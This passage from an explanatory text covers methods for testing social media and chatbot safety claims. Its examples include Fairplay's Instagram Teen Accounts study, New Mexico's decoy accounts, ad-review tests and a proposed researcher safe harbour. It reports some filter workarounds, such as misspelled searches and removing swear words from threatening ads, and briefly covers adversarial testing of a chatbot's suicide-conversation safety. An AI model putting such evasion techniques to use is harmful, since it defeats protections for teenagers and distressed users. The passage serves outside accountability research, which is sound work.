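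The third method is automated collection, or scraping. A program visits public pages, saves the posts and returns later to check for changes. Scraping can show that posts are still up a week after a company promised to remove them. But if the program visits once a day, it will miss most posts that the company removes within an hour, which makes the company look slower at removing posts than it is.

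| Method | A claim it can refute | Main bias | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | "Adults can't message teenagers who don't follow them" | The researcher decides how the accounts behave | How many real users have the same experience |
| Donated data | "We no longer recommend political groups" | Volunteers differ from other users | The feeds of people who did not volunteer |
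| Automated collection | "We remove these posts within a day" | The program sees only public posts that are up when it visits | Private messages, posts already removed and, often, how many people saw a post |

A single counterexample refutes a claim that something never happens, but it is very weak evidence against a claim about a rate. If a program finds 500 hateful posts on a service that reports a prevalence of 0.05%, the company's figure may still be right, because 0.05% of views on a large service is a great many views.

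### Testing Instagram's promises to parents

When Meta launched Teen Accounts in September 2024, it promised parents "peace of mind". Béjar tested that promise with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University, and several child safety organisations. Their results are in Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025).

The team started from Meta's list of 53 safety announcements about Instagram. It left out four that were not mainly about safety and two that it could have tested only by uploading harmful content. For each of the other 47 features, the team wrote a realistic scenario and noted what should happen if the feature worked.

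The researchers created accounts for teenagers, for supervising parents, and for adults and other teenagers who might harass or exploit a child. The teenagers' accounts kept Instagram's default settings, as they might if a parent had just given the teenager a new phone. The researchers tested these accounts immediately and again after two weeks. Béjar carried out the first round of tests in March 2025, and the academics joined him for a second in June and July.

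| Grade | Meaning | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Red | No longer available, or easy to get around in under three minutes | 30 (64%) |
| Yellow | Works, but with a limitation, such as being off by default | 9 (19%) |
| Green | Works, prevents harm and is on by default | 8 (17%) |

All eight features meant to protect teenagers from sensitive content were rated red. One was supposed to block searches about self-harm, but a slightly misspelled search led to accounts that promoted self-harm. On the same screen, an AI-written answer correctly identified the topic. Meta therefore had a system that could interpret the misspelling but did not use it to filter the results.

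Another feature was supposed to warn people before they posted a hurtful comment. The researchers typed "you are so ugly and stupid", an example from Meta's announcement, and got no warning.

Meta announced that it was preventing adults from starting private chats with teenagers who did not follow them. Four years later, in March, an adult could start such a chat by replying to a teenager's Instagram Story. Meta had fixed the fault by the second round of tests, so test results need a date, as safety claims do.

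### Meta's objections

Meta called the report "misleading, dangerously speculative". According to the Associated Press' *Instagram's 'Deliberate Design Choices' Make It Unsafe for Teens Despite Meta Promises*, Meta's most specific complaint was that the report rated many tools on what its authors wanted them to do rather than on what Meta had promised. For example, Fairplay acknowledged that a tool for hiding comments worked as described, but criticised it for leaving the work to the victim.

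This is a fair criticism of the yellow grades, since a tool could do everything Meta had promised and still be graded yellow because users had to switch it on. But even if all nine yellow features counted as successes, 30 of the 47 would still be red. Nine of those 30 never activated and appeared to have been discontinued, and Meta could argue that an old press release is not a current promise. Without those nine features, 21 of the remaining 38, or 55%, were red.

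Meta also objected to the test of Hidden Words, a filter for offensive language. The researchers had sent abusive messages from one teenage account to another, but Meta said the filter was meant only for message requests, which come from people the recipient is not connected to. Fairplay's own summary of Meta's promises supports the company here. But Meta had also promised to filter comments, and the researchers posted an abusive comment that Instagram did not hide.

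Meta added that teenagers with these protections saw less sensitive content and had less unwanted contact. Test accounts can't refute that, because a new account could still come across some sensitive content within two weeks even if teenagers were seeing half as much as before. The company gave no figures in its reply. When RTÉ asked Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, about the findings, she disagreed with the method and cited the company's own research.

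Fairplay did not claim to know how often teenagers meet these harms, and recommended large surveys to find out.

### An insider's tip that anyone can check

Béjar's inside knowledge of Meta ends in 2021, but it helped the researchers decide what to test four years later. Horwitz reported for Reuters that the researchers had received tips from Béjar that Instagram's safety features were flawed. Béjar said he had seen managers reduce good safety ideas to "ineffective features". This gave the team a reason to try the misspellings and workarounds a teenager might use, rather than only check that a tool existed.

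The team published its list of tools and test questions, so others can check the results without having to trust Béjar. Reuters also ran some of its own tests. It found that Instagram had blocked a phrase associated with eating disorders, but a teenage test account could still find eating disorder content by typing the phrase without a space.

Reuters also saw internal documents in which safety employees warned that Meta had not maintained its automated systems for detecting content about eating disorders and self-harm. As a result, the company could not reliably avoid recommending such content to teenagers. This lack of maintenance may explain why the protection failed in the outside tests. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company had since dealt with the internal concerns about blocked search terms by combining a new automated system with human input.

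Laura Edelson, the Northeastern professor who had overseen the academic review, then led a larger study of four platforms. According to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?*, the tests ran from December 2025 to June 2026 with support from the Heat Initiative, a non-profit. The researchers explain in the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing* that they checked whether each feature worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it. They concluded that 51 of 86 features failed.

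| Platform | Features tested | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 11 | 8 (73%) |
| Instagram | 29 | 20 (69%) |
| TikTok | 24 | 12 (50%) |
| YouTube | 22 | 10 (45%) |

These counts come from Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds*. They add up to 50 failures, one fewer than the study's total, so one of the figures is probably slightly wrong.

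Asking separately whether a feature works and whether a child can find it and set it up makes it easier to answer Meta's complaint about standards. Eight of the 51 failures were features that worked but were too hard for a child to find or set up. The other 43, half of all the features tested, were broken or missing. The percentages still cannot be used to rank the platforms by safety, because each feature counts equally. Making every teenager's account private by default, which Instagram does successfully, could protect more children than several minor tools combined.

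TikTok replied that its internal review had confirmed the features worked as intended. TikTok could support this claim by publishing the review. YouTube replied that 84% of parents who had used its supervised accounts said the tools gave them confidence that their child was having a safer experience. That figure measures parents' confidence, which could be high even if the tools did not work.

### Why 20 out of 20 is not a rate for teenagers

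Some tests by campaigners produce figures close to 100%. Fairplay cites one in which Instagram recommended sexual content to every test account. It also cites one in which 97% of the short videos recommended to a single account for a 15-year-old girl were likely to be harmful.

Suppose a researcher creates 20 accounts for 13-year-olds, and Instagram recommends self-harm content to all of them. If p is the true share of such accounts that get this content, the chance of this result is p²⁰. A share of 90% would produce it about 12% of the time, so 90% is quite plausible. A share of 83% would produce it only about 2.5% of the time, the usual cut-off for the lower end of a 95% interval. The researcher can therefore be fairly confident that Instagram would recommend self-harm content to at least 83% of similar accounts.

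Most teenagers' accounts may be nothing like a researcher's test accounts. If 2% of teenagers behave like the test accounts and 83% of that group see self-harm content, while only 1% of other teenagers do, the overall rate is 2.6%. The researcher can't work out the real rate without knowing how many teenagers behave in each way, and Meta holds the records she would need.

The calculation also assumes that the 20 results are independent. If she set up all the accounts on the same afternoon and followed the same script, a temporary fault at Instagram could have affected all of them, which would make her evidence closer to one test than to 20.

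A test that finds no harmful content is also weak evidence that a platform is safe. If none of the 20 accounts saw self-harm content, the share of similar accounts that see it could still be as high as 17%.

### New Mexico's decoy accounts

New Mexico's investigators used test accounts to build the child safety case that Meta lost in March 2026. They created Facebook and Instagram accounts for four fictitious children, according to PhoneArena's *New Mexico lawsuit claims Meta is enabling child exploitation on its platforms*. The Albuquerque Journal reported that the state alleged the accounts quickly attracted thousands of friends and followers, most of them adult men. Some accounts received sexually explicit images without having shown interest in them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial*. If the investigators' records confirm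 this, Meta can't argue that the accounts received those images because investigators had lingered on similar posts.

The state also used decoys in a months-long undercover operation. In May 2024 it charged three men with using Meta's services to solicit sex from children (Montoya Bryan, 2024). Police arrested two of them at a motel where they allegedly expected to meet a 12-year-old girl (ABC 17 News). Academics could not have continued a test to the point of arrest. The arrests are strong evidence that adults with criminal intentions could find and contact the decoy accounts, but an operation with four invented children can't measure how often this happens to real children.

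Stone called the investigation "ethically compromised". According to *New Mexico goes to trial to accuse Meta of facilitating child predators*, he accused the state of using real children's pictures without consent and "aged" accounts, which he said are often hacked and resold. Engadget's *Meta faces another lawsuit over child safety* reported that the investigators used AI-generated photographs, though they may have used different pictures for different accounts.

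The complaint about photographs concerns how the state treated the children in them, and does not make the messages that adults sent any less real. Using aged accounts could affect the results, because a second-hand account may come with its previous owner's contacts and viewing history. Investigators can avoid this by creating new accounts, though these will look less like those of teenagers who have used Instagram for years.

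Judge Bryan Biedscheid refused to exclude the undercover evidence, according to Daily Citizen's *New Mexico Accuses Meta of Egregious Harm to Children in Court Case*. But Hughes (2026) explains in *Meta defense in New Mexico trial rebuts 'marketplace for predators' allegation* that Meta kept out most of the state investigation's findings on how common child sexual abuse material was on its services. Jurors therefore heard more from the investigation about what had happened to particular accounts than about how widespread the problem was.

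### Advertisements that should fail

Outsiders can use advertisements to partly measure how much rule-breaking content a company misses. A tester writes ads that clearly break the rules, submits them and counts how many the company rejects. Since the company should reject every ad, the share it rejects is its recall for that set.

Cybersecurity for Democracy and the campaign group Global Witness tested Facebook's ad review before the US midterm elections of November 2022. They submitted 20 ads that threatened election workers, using language based on real threats, and Facebook's automated review approved 15. According to Engadget's *Facebook failed to stop test ads from threatening midterm election workers*, the team got some initially rejected ads approved by removing swear words and correcting the spelling. The review may have been reacting to the bad language instead of the threats.

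The test used only 20 ads, so the 95% confidence interval for the approval rate is wide, from about 51% to 91%. Even at the lower figure, Facebook would approve about half of such threats. The test didn't measure how many real advertisers submit threats, or how well Facebook handles ordinary posts, which may go through different checks.

The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* describes a test of two of Meta's AI systems. Researchers used Meta's image generator to create images that appeared to break the company's rules, including one of a rifle surrounded by what looked like dead bodies. They added text and submitted the images as ads for users aged 13 to 17. Meta approved them all in less than five minutes. The image generator should not have produced the pictures, and Meta's ad review should have rejected them.

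A Reuters reporter went further and let the ads run, using their real name to promote cryptocurrency investments with advertised returns of more than 14,000% a year, which Meta's rules forbid. TechRound reports that the ads passed review within minutes and reached more than 20,000 people, dozens of whom wrote to ask how to join. Meta's published count of removed scam ads is compatible with this result because it leaves out the ads Meta missed.

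Letting the ads run exposed real people to a false promise, although Reuters did not intend to take anyone's money. A tester can avoid this by cancelling each ad once the company approves it, but then will not learn whether a later check would have caught the ad.

### How to test a chatbot's safety claim

Chatbots are in one respect easier to test than social networks, because a tester can write the user's side of the conversation, see the whole reply and run the same conversation a hundred times.

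Ruth's employer claims that its chatbot responds safely in 95% of conversations about suicide. An outsider who had never seen her documents could write 100 long conversations, run them through the public version and have clinicians grade the replies without knowing which company's chatbot wrote them. If they graded 60 of the 100 as safe, the 95% confidence interval for the safe rate would run from about 50% to 70%. The company could no longer claim that its 95% figure applied to long conversations like these.

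The company could still argue that long conversations are rare in real use, and only it knows the actual proportion. If the chatbot responds safely in 95% of short conversations and 60% of long ones, its overall rate is 91.5% when one conversation in ten is long and nearly 95% when one in a hundred is.

Conversations designed to trick the chatbot will produce more failures than those a distressed person would write. Running each conversation only once is also unreliable, because chatbots can answer the same question differently each time. The tester should publish the conversations, the grading rules, the date and the model's name. The tester should also say whether the tests used the app or the version sold to software developers, because the two may have different safeguards.

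Repeating the same conversations after an update would show whether the company had improved the chatbot. But once the conversations are public, the company could train the chatbot to handle them without making it safer in others. Testers could reduce this problem by keeping half of the conversations secret for later tests.

### Facebook's action against the Ad Observatory

A company that dislikes an outside test can shut down the accounts behind it or threaten to sue. Edelson learned this in 2020, when she and Damon McCoy, who later testified for New Mexico, ran the Ad Observatory at New York University. Volunteers installed the project's browser extension, Ad Observer, which collected the ads Facebook showed them, along with limited information about how advertisers had targeted them. Edelson and McCoy found that Facebook's public library of political ads, which the company presented as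 comprehensive, was missing tens of thousands of ads.

On 16 October 2020, Facebook demanded that Edelson and her colleagues stop using the extension because its terms forbade automated collection without permission, and they refused. Facebook shut down their accounts on 3 August 2021, hours after Edelson told the company that they were studying disinformation about the attack on the US Capitol, according to a timeline from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented them. The timing is suspicious, but the dispute was already nearly ten months old. The shutdown also cut off their access to Facebook's official tools, which were the ad library's data feed and CrowdTangle.

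Facebook argued it had to protect users' privacy and cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC objected that Facebook had misused the settlement, according to a Reuters headline collected by infoDOCKET (2021). Mozilla's *Why Facebook's claims about the Ad Observer are wrong* pointed out that anyone could inspect the extension's code, and that it collected demographic details only from volunteers who chose to share them. Cambridge Analytica, by contrast, got data about millions of people who had never agreed to take part.

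In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that had published critical reports about hate speech on the platform. The suit was partly over the group's automated collection of posts. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. Even a failed lawsuit can discourage research by small groups that can't afford a lawyer.

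### Proposals for a legal safe harbour

Researchers in the United States face two main legal risks. A company can sue them for breaking its terms of service, which often ban automated data collection and accounts created for research. They may also face civil or criminal liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against hacking. The Supreme Court narrowed that law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but it left open whether a ban in a website's terms can make access illegal.

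In 2022, the Knight First Amendment Institute proposed a safe harbour, a law that would protect researchers and journalists from both risks. It would cover test accounts, donated data and automated collection, provided that the project:

- aims to inform the public about a matter of public concern
- takes reasonable steps to protect users' privacy
- takes reasonable steps to avoid misleading users, if it involves test accounts
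- does not put a significant burden on the service
- does not give the information to a government body.

Senators Chris Coons, Rob Portman and Amy Klobuchar included nearly the same text in a draft bill. In the European Union, some researchers already have a legal right to public data.

The privacy objection is serious, because a program that collects public posts for a study of hate speech could also build a database of people's faces or political opinions without their consent. The Institute replies that researchers would have to secure the data and get consent before identifying private individuals. These safeguards work well for donated ads but less well for scraped posts, because a reader can often find the author of a quoted post by searching for its words.

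Companies also worry about abuse. Facebook rejected an earlier version of the proposal, saying it could not tell good-faith projects from bad ones. Under the Institute's draft, a court would decide that instead, and researchers would have to prove that they had met the conditions. Facebook could still block suspicious programs and sue spammers. However, a dishonest project might collect a lot of data before a court ruled against it.

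Some useful tests would still lack protection. The ban on giving information to government bodies is meant to prevent surveillance, but a researcher who found adults contacting children could lose her protection by sending the records to an attorney general. The draft also defines a platform as a service for public interactions between users, so it would probably not cover someone who tested a chatbot in private conversations.
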